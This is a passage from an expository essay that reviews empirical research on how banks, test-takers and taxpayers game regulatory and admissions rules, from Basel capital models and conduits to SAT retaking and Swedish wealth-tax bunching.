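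*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tested how German banks used this freedom. Supervisors approved models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements did not. The bank had to report a chance of default for both kinds. The table covers almost 300,000 yearly observations of company loans from 2008 to 2012.

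| Loans by German banks with internal models | Estimate did not affect capital | Estimate affected capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average reported chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks were slightly too pessimistic about the first group of loans and much too optimistic about the second. Differences between borrowers cannot explain this, because the researchers also compared estimates for the same company in the same year and found that they were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected capital.

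The error was largest among the loans that banks rated safest. In the safest quarter, banks reported an average default chance of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these portfolios by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent. The estimates were too low in every year of the recovery, as well as during the recession, when any forecast might look too low.

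Banks don't seem to have lowered their default estimates on existing loans, which a supervisor might have noticed. The problem came from new lending. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. One explanation is that loan officers stopped recording doubts that the numerical data would not show, such as a poor opinion of a company's managers.

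Reported risks could also be too low without any bad intent. Suppose three banks honestly estimate the same company's chance of default at 1, 2 and 3 per cent. The bank with the lowest estimate needs the least capital, so it can offer the cheapest loan and win the business. Only its estimate reaches the supervisor, so reported risks end up too low on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but think the banks knew the loans were riskier than reported, since they charged more interest on the loans they reported as safer. This is good evidence, though the researchers could work out interest rates for only about 4 per cent of the sample.

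### Banks that were short of capital

American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked at 15 very large banks that had to report a chance of default for the loans they shared, and compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25 per cent below the median, and another's were 69 per cent above it.

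Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, by about 0.07 percentage points for each percentage point of capital ratio, or a tenth of the typical estimate of 0.7 per cent. Across whole portfolios, the difference between banks with low and high capital reached one percentage point. The pattern also held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not just reflect some banks being bolder than others. Their method shows which banks were optimistic relative to their peers, but not whose estimates were correct.

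Both studies use the shape of the Basel formula to explain their results, but the results are opposite. In Germany, under-reporting was worst for safe borrowers, where a small cut in the risk estimate saves a lot of capital. In the United States, the link between under-reporting and low capital was strongest for risky borrowers, where saving the same amount takes a larger cut. The studies measured different things, so both results could be right, but a theory that could explain either result gets little support from one of them. The link between under-reporting and low capital is firmer because it appears in both countries.

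Rule gaming also appears in trading. Banks set aside capital for trading losses using value-at-risk, the daily loss they expect to exceed on only one day in a hundred. The Basel rules scaled this figure up to a ten-day period and multiplied it by at least three. If losses exceeded the reported figure on five or more days in a year, the multiplier could rise, reaching four after ten breaches.

Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is $100 million, which means it needs $300 million of capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $240 million. If it is then caught out ten times, its requirement rises to $320 million, $20 million more than if it had reported honestly. The penalty also comes later, when the bank may find capital easier to raise.

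*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts breaches at 16 large banks in North America and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank with honest and accurate models should have about 0.63 breaches a quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Unusually volatile markets could explain the rise during the crisis, so the researchers looked at which banks had the breaches. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had about 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter, even after accounting for market-wide shocks and lasting differences between banks.

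A bank that had just reached the threshold of five breaches already faced many of the consequences of extra scrutiny, so it had less to lose from another breach. Banks just above the threshold went on to have almost five times as many breaches as banks just below it. Bad models that failed repeatedly could also produce this pattern, but Begley and colleagues argue that model quality is unlikely to drop suddenly at the fifth breach.

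### Moving loans out of sight

Before the financial crisis, a bank could also cut its capital requirement by holding assets through a conduit, a separate company it set up for the purpose. The conduit bought mortgages and other long-term assets with money it borrowed from investors for 30 days or less. These investors wanted safety, so the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

If a bank promised to cover all losses on assets, regulators required as much capital as for a loan on its own books. They required little or no capital for a "liquidity guarantee", under which the bank would pay only if the assets had not defaulted. Banks therefore wrote contracts in which an asset counted as defaulted only after, for example, its credit rating had fallen below a certain grade. Investors lent for 30 days and would almost always be due repayment before that happened, so the bank bore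 nearly all the risk anyway. Under American rules from 2004, $100 of assets could require $8 of capital on the bank's books but only about 80 cents in a conduit.

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, found that conduits had borrowed $1.3 trillion by July 2007. Citigroup's conduits alone owed $93 billion, slightly more than the bank's entire core capital. Three comparisons suggest that saving capital was an important motive:

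- In Spain and Portugal, regulators required the same capital whether assets were in a conduit or not, and banks there sponsored none.
- After American regulators confirmed the lenient treatment in 2004, borrowing under liquidity guarantees from commercial banks rose from $500 billion to $900 billion in three years.
- Banks with less equity relative to their total assets made more use of liquidity guarantees, but not of the full guarantees that saved no capital.

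The exploit was publicly known by 2003, when the rating agency Moody's published a guide to conduits that described the capital saving. A bank needed lawyers to set up a conduit, but it did not have to discover the exploit itself. Regulators had chosen the rule that made it profitable.

When investors stopped lending to conduits in August 2007, the banks had to honour their guarantees. All investors with liquidity guarantees got their money back. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, depending on how far the assets fell in value.

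### Shrinking for New Year

After the crisis, regulators began to require extra capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. They score each bank on 13 indicators, including its derivatives and its short-term lending, and sort the scores into bands. Moving up a band can raise a bank's requirement by 0.5 to 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. The score has relied on figures from the last day of the year, so a bank can lower it by shrinking briefly in December, a practice known as window dressing.

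Year-end falls in activity do not prove gaming, since markets are quiet over the holidays and many other rules use the same date. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) therefore compares banks whose scores lay close to the edge of a band with banks further away. It covers 70 of the world's largest banks from 2010 to 2022. The two groups behaved similarly until the extra requirements took effect in 2016, after which the banks near an edge cut their derivatives much more at year-end than the others.

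The researchers attribute about half of the year-end fall to the scoring rules. That half is roughly €30 trillion of contracts, or 5 per cent of the world total, though their later summary, *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework* (2024), gives 3 to 5 per cent. These are face values, which greatly exceed the money at risk. A contract to swap the interest on €100 million counts as €100 million, although only the interest changes hands. Derivatives make up less than 7 per cent of a bank's score, so this very large adjustment improved banks' scores only slightly.

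All 70 banks are huge and well advised, so this is one of the better tests of how much stakes matter when sophistication is similar. Skill may still play a part. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found more window dressing among banks with more to gain, but also among banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

The Basel Committee has proposed using averages over the year instead of year-end values, according to The Full FX's *Basel Committee Seeks to Clamp Down on G-SIB “Window Dressing”*. A bank that holds €100 billion of some asset all year but cuts it to €60 billion on 31 December would then report almost €100 billion. It would have to hold less for months to lower the average much.

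### Ratings and headline rates

Banks also designed products to earn high credit ratings, which their customers relied on. One such product was the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a security backed by a pool of loans or bonds. Suppose a bank pools $100 million of risky loans and sells claims on them in two slices. The junior investors, who put in $30 million, take the first losses, so the senior investors lose money only if losses exceed $30 million. The senior slice can deserve the top rating, AAA, even though every loan is risky. Whether it does depends on how likely many loans are to fail together, which is hard to estimate.

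*The Alchemy of CDO Credit Ratings*, by Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz (2009), studied 3,912 of these slices. The average loan in the pools was rated B+, well below investment grade, while most of the securities backed by those loans were rated AAA. The deals were also very similar to one another. The paper argued that issuers, who could run the rating agency's own software, had built their deals to fit its model.

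John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model implied. The adjustments were biggest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slice, and the CDOs with the biggest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades. Issuers pay the agencies for ratings, so this looks more like influence over the agency than skill at finding loopholes in its model.

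Some of the buyers were banks themselves. A conduit run by the German bank IKB had borrowed $16.7 billion by January 2007, and 95 per cent of its assets were CDOs and similar securities. IKB was sophisticated enough to run a conduit, yet it needed a rescue that summer. The important skill was checking the rating, which few buyers could do.

Households were in an even weaker position. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, studied about 55,000 investment products that banks sold to the European public. These products advertise a headline rate, the return a buyer gets if everything goes well. Suppose one pays 8 per cent if three named shares all rise over the year, and otherwise returns the buyer's money. If all three rise one year in four, the average return is 2 per cent, less than a savings account paying 3 per cent.

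Célérier and Vallée found that more complex products offered higher headline rates, and that products with higher headline rates earned the banks more and exposed buyers to more risk. A bank gains from this kind of complexity because its customers can't price the product as easily as it can. If they could, an inflated headline rate would win the bank no business.

### What the size of a bank shows

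The largest banks exploit capital rules more than small ones, partly because small ones rarely get the chance. Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study by Behn and colleagues applied to use internal models, and their average assets were €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the rest. The high fixed cost of building the models kept small banks out. Nobody can tell from these data what a small savings bank would have reported with an approved model.

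The model-using banks also had a stronger motive to under-report. Before the reform, their equity averaged 4.2 per cent of assets, against 6.4 per cent at the other banks. Among the model-using banks, under-reporting was worst at those with the lowest capital ratios, and the quarter of loans made by the best-capitalized banks showed none.

Among the banks that had models, the larger ones understated default risk less. This goes against the claim that more sophisticated actors game more, but the larger banks may have been gaming something else. The more advanced models approach also lets a bank estimate other inputs, such as how much it will lose after a default, and German loans under that approach had lower risk weights but higher losses. The researchers had too little data to confirm this pattern by comparing loans to the same company, so gaming of these inputs remains a suspicion.

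The strongest evidence comes from following the same bank as its capital changes. In the quarter after its capital falls, its reported risks become less reliable, though its experts are unlikely to have become more skilled in that time. Banks seem to have needed expertise and size to use this exploit, and to have used it more when they needed capital.

### The output floor in 2026

Basel III limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Its output floor prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5 per cent of what the standard weights would give. Suppose the standard weight on all of a bank's loans is 100 per cent and its models produce 35 per cent. The floor would raise the capital required for each $100 of loans from $2.80 to $5.80. The floor's great advantage is that supervisors do not have to prove that the models are biased.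 Its drawback is that a bank whose loans really are that safe must hold as much capital as one that has deliberately understated its risks.

The European Union is phasing in the output floor, which stands at 55 per cent in 2026 and is due to reach 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary relief for some loans until the end of 2032. Walker (2025), in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor*, put the eventual rise in banks' risk-weighted assets at 8 per cent on average.

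Wilkes (2026) reported in May, in *Europe's next chore*, that American regulators had rejected the floor, leaving European regulators to decide whether to keep a limit that their banks' American rivals would not face. The American plan was still a proposal then, and Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that it had no deadline.

Wilkes (2026) reports in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* that France's bank supervisor wants permanent changes to the EU's output floor, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands have resisted. Walker (2026) calculates in *Rewriting the output floor* that making the temporary relief permanent would cut capital requirements by 2033 more than any other option under discussion.

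Alexander (2026) reported on 1 December, in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, that the French supervisor argues repairs to banks' models have already dealt with unjustified differences in risk weights. The European Central Bank's review of internal models, which began in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations. The German default data end in 2012, so they cannot show whether the repairs worked.

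## Coaching, retaking and extra time in admissions tests

An inflated exam mark is harder to detect than a bank's understated risks. Defaults eventually expose the bank, but nobody sees what the student would have scored without help. American colleges have long used two entrance exams, the SAT and the ACT. The SAT has a maths section and a verbal section, each marked from 200 to 800, for a maximum of 1600. From 2005 to 2016 it also had a writing section, which raised the maximum to 2400.

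A student can raise her score by learning what the test is meant to measure, such as algebra. She can also learn the test itself. For example, if a question asks which of four numbers solves an equation, she can try each number instead of solving it. She can retake the exam if she does badly, or change the conditions by getting extra time or having someone correct her answers.

Learning algebra is not gaming, even if the student's parents paid a tutor to teach it. Trying the four numbers is gaming to the extent that it raises her mark without making her readier for college. Extra time is gaming if she doesn't need it, but if she is dyslexic and reads slowly, it can make her score a better guide to what she knows.

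### The gap between rich and poor

Chetty, Deming and Friedman (2023), in *Diversifying Society's Leaders?*, matched the scores of 5.1 million students who took the SAT or ACT in 2011, 2013 or 2015 to their parents' tax records. Children from the richest 1 per cent of families, with incomes above $611,000, were 13 times as likely as children from low-income families to score at least 1300, according to the Harvard Gazette's *New study finds wide gap in SAT/ACT test scores* (2023). Miller reported in the New York Times that more than a quarter of the richest group reached that score, compared with 5 per cent of middle-class students. About a quarter of children from the poorest fifth of families took either exam, compared with at least 80 per cent from the richest fifth.

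David Deming, one of the economists who did the research, told the Harvard Gazette that the gap builds up over 18 years. Children already differ in vocabulary and readiness to learn when they start kindergarten, and the differences grow mainly outside school, through things like summer courses. Most of this teaches children something the exams are supposed to measure. If Deming is right, most of the gap is unfair but doesn't come from gaming.

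### What coaching adds

Coaching companies used to advertise average gains of more than 100 points, and some private tutors claimed more than 200. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* (2001), by the education researcher Derek Briggs, used a national survey of students who finished school in about 1992 to show why such figures mislead. Students who took the PSAT, a practice version of the SAT, and later the SAT itself gained about 60 points on average, with or without coaching. The gains that companies report therefore include improvement their customers would have made anyway.

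Coached students also came from richer families and were more motivated, though they were not clearly stronger academically. Among students with the same PSAT scores, those who took a commercial course gained 33 points more than those who did not. When Briggs accounted for family background and school record, the difference fell to 22 points. It fell to 21 when he also accounted for motivation and other kinds of preparation.

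Two other national surveys gave similar results. Powers and Rock (1998), in *Effects of Coaching on SAT I*, used a survey of more than 4,000 test-takers, about 500 of whom had attended coaching programmes outside school. Domingue and Briggs (2009), in *Using Linear Regression and Propensity Score Matching*, compared coached students with uncoached ones who seemed equally likely to sign up for coaching, given their family backgrounds, grades and ambitions.

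| Study | When students took the SAT | Points added in maths | Points added in verbal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briggs | about 1992 | 15 | 6 |
| Powers and Rock | 1995–96 | 13–18 | 6–12 |
| Domingue and Briggs | 2003–04 | 11–15 | 6–9 |

Another review, by Briggs, put the total gain at about 30 points, according to Education Week (2011). Some of that small gain may not come from gaming, since coaching courses usually review the subject matter as well as teach the test format.

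These gains are far too small to explain the gap. Suppose coaching adds 30 points, every child from the richest 1 per cent gets it, and no poor child does. If 27 per cent of the richest children reach 1300, and their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 200 points, then about 22 per cent would reach it without coaching. They would still be about 11 times as likely as the poorest children to do so. The true effect must be smaller, because many rich children get no coaching. Only 23 per cent of the students in Domingue and Briggs's main sample had taken a commercial course.

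Critics reply that averages hide what the best coaching can do. *Redux*, by FairTest, a group that campaigns against heavy reliance on the exams, describes a course in which the mathematics professor Jack Kaplan taught 34 students over six summers. Each got 20 hours of classes and at least seven of individual tutoring, and their maths scores rose by 78 points on average. If they would have gained 33 points anyway, as students in the 1992 survey did in maths between the PSAT and the SAT, the course added about 45. That is three times the usual estimate, but 34 students who chose an intensive course are a small and unusual group. Briggs's *Comment* (2002), on an earlier study by Kaplan, had called the evidence for such claims thin.

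Rich families may also buy better coaching. Domingue and Briggs found that coaching added 15 points in maths and 9 in verbal for students from the most advantaged quarter of families, compared with 5 and 2 for everyone else. Among the students most likely to be coached, who were also the most affluent, the estimated gains were 72 and 65 points. The same method gave an estimated loss of 18 points in maths and 13 in verbal for the students least likely to be coached. Coaching is unlikely to do that much harm, so both extreme estimates probably reflect differences between students that the researchers could not measure. Even if coaching had added 137 points to the score of every child in the top 1 per cent and nothing to any poor child's, removing those gains would still leave the richest children nearly five times as likely as poor children to reach 1300.

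The College Board, which runs the SAT, has also dropped some types of question that seemed easy to coach, such as antonyms. Using the same method on surveys from 1992 and 2003–04, researchers estimated that coaching raised maths scores by 15 points in the first and 11 in the second, and verbal scores by 6 points in both. Coaching may have become slightly less effective, but the change is small enough to be chance.

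A small gain can still affect whether a student is admitted. Gewertz (2009), in *Entrance-Exam Coaching*, reports that a substantial minority of colleges use fixed cutoffs or treat a small rise in scores as significant. At a college with a cutoff of 1300, an extra 20 points may get a student on 1280 admitted but make no difference to a student on 1350.

### Taking the test again

Students can also gain by taking the exam twice. Nearly three quarters of the four-year colleges that use SAT scores say they consider only an applicant's best result, and most of these combine the best score from each section, which is called superscoring. A student who gets 600 in maths and 500 in verbal, then 550 and 560 on her second attempt, has totals of 1100 and 1110 but a superscore of 1160. She gains 50 points over her better attempt because colleges count only her luckier score in each section.

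Goodman, Gurantz and Smith (2019), in *Take Two! SAT Retaking and College Enrollment Gaps*, studied how much retaking the SAT helps, using the records of about 12 million students who finished school between 2006 and 2014. Students who retake the exam may be more ambitious than those who don't, so they compared students who scored just below and just above round numbers. Because students like round numbers, those who scored 1290 were slightly more likely to try again than those who scored 1300, although the two groups were otherwise nearly identical. The difference averaged 0.9 percentage points, which was enough to measure the effect of retaking because the sample was so large. If an extra 0.9 per cent of students retake the exam and the whole group's average superscore ends up 0.9 points higher, the extra retakers must have gained about 100 points on average.

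On the 2400-point scale, retakers' second totals were 46 points higher than their first, and their superscores were 88 points higher. Nearly half of the 88-point gain came from the way colleges combine scores. The researchers could not tell how much of the rest came from learning more and how much from getting used to the test. On the 1600-point scale, 46 points is about 31, so a second attempt, which costs about $50, adds at least as much to a score as a typical coaching course.

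About 54 per cent of students retook the exam. Low-income students were 21 percentage points less likely to do so than high-income students, even though they had more to gain. Retaking added about 109 points to low-income students' superscores and made them about 30 percentage points more likely to enrol at a four-year college, whereas high-income students' enrolment hardly changed. These enrolment figures may overstate the effect for students in general, since students who retake an exam to reach a round number may be unusually determined.

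Fees explain some of the difference. Low-income students could apply for a waiver to take the exam twice for free, but 43 per cent of those with family incomes below $30,000 had not used one. Even among students who took their first exam for free, 53 per cent did not take the free second one. Many students also seem not to have known the rules. When the researchers typed "retaking the SAT is" into Google, it suggested "Is retaking the SAT bad?" Students who first took the exam in their final year had little time to retake it, and the date of the first attempt predicted retaking better than anything else the researchers measured.

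In the formula for adopting an exploit, poorer students had a larger gain and paid no fee if they got a waiver. The exploit can still be hard for them to find, because nobody at home or school has told them that colleges ignore the lower score. The skill they need is knowing how admissions work, which a well-informed parent or school counsellor can supply.

Goodman and colleagues calculate that if low-income students had retaken the exam as often as high-income ones, the 250-point gap in superscores would have shrunk by about 23 points, or 9 per cent. The gap in first scores was already 226 points. Colleges could remove the advantage of retaking by averaging all of an applicant's scores, but admissions officers told researchers that superscores raise a college's position in published rankings. The colleges may therefore be gaming a metric too.

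### Checking scores against college grades

If coaching and retaking inflated richer students' scores, those students should do worse at college than poorer students with the same scores. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, tested this among students who entered several Ivy-Plus universities (the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford) between 2017 and 2023. Students with the same score earned similar first-year grades whether they came from more or less advantaged high schools. If anything, those from less advantaged schools did slightly worse.

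This is good evidence against large distortions, but it could easily miss small ones. Students with a perfect score averaged 0.43 grade points more, on a four-point scale, than students with 1200. At that rate, a student whose score was inflated by 30 points would earn grades only about 0.03 points lower than her score predicted. The comparison also covers only admitted students, and family advantages that help with an entrance exam may also help in college. Even so, Frankel and Kartik's worry that high stakes make a score reveal gaming ability does not seem to apply to most of what the SAT measures at these universities.

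### Extra time

American schools and testing companies have to adjust exam conditions for disabled students, usually by giving them more time. In 2004, Brent Bridgeman and two colleagues at the testing company ETS estimated how much extra time would raise the scores of students in general, by putting fewer questions into a section of the same length. More time per question added less than 10 points in verbal and less than 30 in maths, which is about as much as a coaching course adds. High scorers gained most, and students who scored 400 or below in a section gained nothing.

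Until 2003 the College Board flagged scores that students had earned with extra time, so colleges could treat them differently. After it stopped, a student who got extra time without needing it no longer risked making colleges suspicious.

The California State Auditor investigated extra time on the SAT in 2000. About 1.2 per cent of the state's 1999 graduates who took the test had received extra time, and they were disproportionately white, affluent or privately educated. The auditor's staff examined 330 students' files and found a questionable basis for extra time in 60 of them, or 18 per cent. If those files were typical, about one test-taker in 460 had extra time on questionable grounds. The auditor also concluded that other students were probably not getting help they needed.

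By 2019 the numbers had grown. Newspapers examined federal data on "504 plans", named after a section of a 1973 disability law, in which schools list the adjustments a student should get. Many of these plans, though not all, include extra time. The Wall Street Journal found that 4.2 per cent of students at public schools in wealthy areas had one, compared with 1.6 per cent in poor areas. The New York Times found a rate of 5.8 per cent in the richest 1 per cent of school districts, about double the national average.

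We can't tell from these figures how many families are abusing the system. If 4 per cent of students everywhere have a condition that justifies a plan, the wealthy schools are giving out about the right number and the poor ones are missing more than half of the students who qualify. If the true rate is 1.6 per cent everywhere, more than half of the plans at wealthy schools are unjustified. The 4 per cent assumption is probably closer to the truth, because childhood disability is generally more common in poorer families. Poor parents may not know that they can ask the school for an evaluation, and a private one can cost several thousand dollars. That cost stops poor families from exploiting the system, but it also keeps disabled children from getting help they are entitled to.

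The gap continues at university. Rose Horowitch reported in The Atlantic in December 2025 that more than 20 per cent of undergraduates at Harvard and Brown were registered as disabled, along with 34 per cent at Amherst and 38 per cent at Stanford. At public two-year colleges, only 3 to 4 per cent of students received adjustments. The figures for selective universities cover conditions from anxiety to physical disability, and not everyone who registers gets extra time. At Stanford, 24 per cent of undergraduates were receiving academic or housing adjustments that autumn. Some of the difference may come from unnecessary diagnoses, and some must come from students who got a diagnosis because their families could afford one, and who might not have reached Stanford without it. Only a review of individual files, like the one in California, could start to separate these causes, and even a doctor's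 report in those files may rest largely on what the student said.

### The 2019 fraud case

Some parents also used extra time to cheat. In March 2019 American prosecutors charged 50 people in a scheme run by William Singer, a college admissions consultant. Singer told parents to get extra time for their children, which could allow a student to take the exam away from her own school. He then told them to choose one of two test centres where he had bribed the staff. Singer paid Mark Riddell, a Harvard graduate, to take the exam for the student or correct her answers afterwards. Parents usually paid between $15,000 and $75,000 per exam. The actress Felicity Huffman paid $15,000, and her daughter's score was about 400 points above her PSAT result.

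That is more than ten times the gain from ordinary coaching, and the students contributed nothing to it. Some did not know about the cheating. Their parents needed money, a willingness to commit fraud and an introduction to Singer, who supplied the skill. The case is a clear example of hired sophistication, though few rich families took part. (Some teachers have also altered pupils' answers, but for their own benefit.) Investigators first learned of the scheme from a suspect in an unrelated securities case who was hoping for leniency, so the number of families they caught is a poor guide to how many others have cheated.

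### When colleges stop requiring the tests

Colleges could prevent all of this by ignoring the exams, but most have only made scores optional. Several hundred had done so by early 2020, and nearly all the rest followed during the COVID-19 pandemic, though the University of California moved to exclude scores altogether. The most selective colleges have since changed course. By March 2025, eight of the twelve Ivy-Plus universities had announced that they would require scores again, and Princeton followed that October with a requirement for students entering in 2028. Most other American colleges still leave the choice to applicants.

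Making scores optional gives applicants a new way to game admissions, by hiding a bad result. At the universities that Friedman and colleagues studied, students who submitted no score went on to earn about the same grades as students who had scored just below 1300, a low score there. But using the option well requires knowing how admissions officers read scores. According to Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine, high-achieving applicants whose parents had not been to college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores, because selective colleges judge a score against the applicant's background. An applicant who compared her score only with the college's average might withhold one that would have got her in.

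Without scores, colleges also have to rely more on other things that money can improve. Chetty and colleagues found that applicants from the top 1 per cent were 58 per cent more likely to get into an Ivy-Plus college than middle-class applicants with the same scores. Almost a third of that advantage came from higher ratings for things like extracurricular activities and leadership, and applicants from private schools were especially likely to get such ratings. These ratings did not predict success after college once the researchers allowed for which college students had attended, whereas test scores predicted it well. If richer families are gaming admissions, they may be doing it more through activities and personal qualities than through the SAT. But the ratings may not be meant to predict career success, since colleges may value a good violinist for other reasons.

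### Do abler students game more?

An exam score is a rough measure of ability, which tax records and bank accounts lack, so retaking allows an unusually direct test of the first premise, that more sophisticated people game more. The share of students who retook the SAT rose steadily with their first score, peaked at more than 65 per cent among those with between 1800 and 2000 points out of 2400, and fell only among the top 5 per cent. High scorers retook the exam more often than low scorers even though their totals rose by less, 22 points compared with 91.

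That fits the first premise but does not show that ability was the cause. High scorers usually come from more advantaged families and are more likely to be aiming for a college where a few points matter. A weak student can book a second sitting as easily as a clever one once both know that colleges will ignore the worse result. Rich families also buy more coaching and obtain more extra time, but these advantages depend on money, advice or a diagnosis provided by someone other than the student. None of these advantages is large enough to explain much of the score gap. The only case in which a score rose by hundreds of points was a crime in which someone else took the exam.

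## Separating skill from stakes and fixed costs

Researchers could not use SAT records to separate students' ability from their families' advantages. The second premise of the scaling argument is that sophisticated people game rules more because they are sophisticated. Testing it requires comparing people who differ in skill but have about the same reasons and opportunities to use an exploit.

Under the formula for adopting an exploit, a study of the effect of skill has to compare people with the same amount at stake, the same price for advice, the same risk of detection and similar scruples. They also need the same opportunity, so the study should not compare employees, whose firms report their pay, with people who are paid in cash.

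Matching people too closely can hide part of the effect of skill, though. Suppose clever people start companies more often, partly because they know that owners can pay less tax. Comparing owners only with other owners misses that effect. Ignoring ownership overstates the effect of skill, because it attributes to skill every tax advantage of owning a company, even for people who started one for other reasons. The true effect often lies between the two results.

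### Ability tests and tax returns in Sweden

Sweden used to require young men to enlist, usually in the year they turned 18, and to take a test of logical, verbal, spatial and technical ability. Refusing could mean a fine or prison, so the scores cover about 90 per cent of men in the relevant age groups, not just those who wanted to be soldiers. Most of the men had no career or wealth of their own yet, so wealth they gained later cannot have raised their scores.

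Spencer Bastani and Daniel Waldenström matched these scores to tax records to see how men responded to a kink in the income tax schedule, a point above which the rate on each extra krona jumps. Men can avoid the higher rate by keeping their taxable income at or just below the kink. The more men do this, the more incomes bunch there.

Suppose the marginal tax rate on salary rises from 30 to 50 per cent at 400,000 kronor, and a consultant who owns his company has earned 420,000. If he takes the last 20,000 as a dividend taxed at 25 per cent, he saves 5,000 kronor and his salary is exactly at the kink.

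Bastani and Waldenström found that men in the top tenth for ability responded to a large kink twice as strongly as the average man, and three times as strongly as men in the bottom tenth. This was partly because business owners relabelled labour income as capital income, as the consultant does.

A kink equalizes stakes well because everyone near it has roughly the same taxable income and faces the same jump in the tax rate, so an able man gains no more than anyone else from each krona he moves. It equalizes opportunity much less well, because most employees cannot relabel their pay. Bastani and another co-author had earlier estimated a response of zero among Swedish wage earners, as David Seim notes in an online appendix to his research on Sweden's wealth tax.

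Differences in business ownership could produce a gradient like this one even if ability did not affect how well owners used the exploit. Suppose 30 per cent of men in the top tenth own companies, compared with 10 per cent in the bottom tenth, and half of the owners in each group relabel some income. Then 15 per cent of the top group and 5 per cent of the bottom group do so, a ratio of three to one. The ratio between the top and bottom tenths is therefore best read as an upper estimate of ability's effect among business owners.

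### The wealth tax

*Real or Evasion Responses to the Wealth Tax?* (Seim 2012) used the same test scores but could hold more factors constant. Until 2007, Swedes paid 1.5 per cent a year on net wealth above a threshold, which was 1.5 million kronor for single people from 2002. Banks and other institutions reported most assets to the tax office, but taxpayers had to correct the total themselves, for instance by adding cars and boats.

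Seim found very little bunching in the wealth that institutions reported, but clear bunching in the wealth that taxpayers declared after their own corrections. When the government moved the threshold, the bunching moved with it immediately. People cannot change their savings that fast, so they were probably changing what they declared.

He then compared men of higher and lower ability in two ways. In one, he looked for an unusual number of households near the threshold. In the other, he counted households that were above the threshold according to the institutions but just below it on their own returns. The figures give the extra households as a multiple of the number expected in a narrow band of wealth at the threshold.

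| Measure of bunching | Higher ability | Lower ability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess near the threshold, upper and lower halves by ability | 1.10 | 0.42 | 2.6 |
| Excess near the threshold, top and bottom quarters | 0.97 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Households that moved to within 40,000 kronor below the threshold, upper and lower halves | 0.89 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| Households that moved to within 100,000 kronor below it, upper and lower halves | 1.71 | 1.13 | 1.5 |

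More able men bunched more on every measure, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the method. The largest ratio is the least reliable, because the estimate for the bottom quarter is so imprecise that the true value could be zero. Counting households directly gives a ratio of about one and a half, and it doesn't require guessing what the distribution of wealth would have looked like without the tax.

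Seim also compared men with similar wages, wealth, types of asset and education. Among them, a test score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.6 to 1.1 percentage point higher chance of landing just below the threshold. The average man in the top quarter scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average man in the bottom quarter, so his chance is roughly 1.5 to 2.8 points higher. Among men who reduced their declared wealth, those with higher scores reduced it by about 13 to 18 per cent more for each standard deviation.

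These estimates are between a sixth and a third larger without the adjustment for education. Clever people stay in school longer, so some of what the adjustment removes may be a real effect of ability. Family background could instead make the estimates too large, since a boy from a rich family might both score well and later use his father's accountant. The men were also younger than most people who paid the tax.

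Seim considered whether abler men had better ways of evading. In 576 observations of fines for tax evasion, abler men's fines were no lower after he controlled for the amount evaded, wealth and income. This evidence is limited because it covers only people the authorities caught, and able evaders may get caught less often. He also found no significant link between ability and either patience or willingness to take risks, but with only 153 men in that sample, he could easily have missed one.

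His own explanation is that more able men understood the tax better. In his model, people take a tax into account only if the gain outweighs the effort, such as time spent reading the rules. That effort is smaller for more able people, as is the term F(k) in the adoption formula.

The median household that bunched saved only 3,300 kronor, or about $400, by keeping 220,000 kronor out of the tax. Suppose an able man would spend the time and trouble to work out how to do this if it saved him at least 1,000 kronor, and a less able man if it saved him at least 5,000. Only the able man will do it to save 3,300, but both will do it to save 33,000. If Seim's explanation is right, ability should matter most where the possible savings are modest, and less among the very rich.

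In a later article on the tax, *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, Seim (2017) compared what people declared with records of their assets that the tax office did not have, and attributed around a third of their response to the tax to understated assets. The abstract does not mention ability. The 2012 draft used downward corrections in general as a proxy for evasion, so its figures for abler men may include some honest or legal corrections.

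### When evasion takes no skill

The same tax shows how much evasion increases when it becomes easier. Until 1993 every Swedish taxpayer had to report their wealth on the annual return. From 1994 to 1996 only people above the threshold, about the richest tenth, had to do so. Anyone slightly above it could evade the tax by leaving the boxes blank, even though the tax office had reports on most of their wealth.

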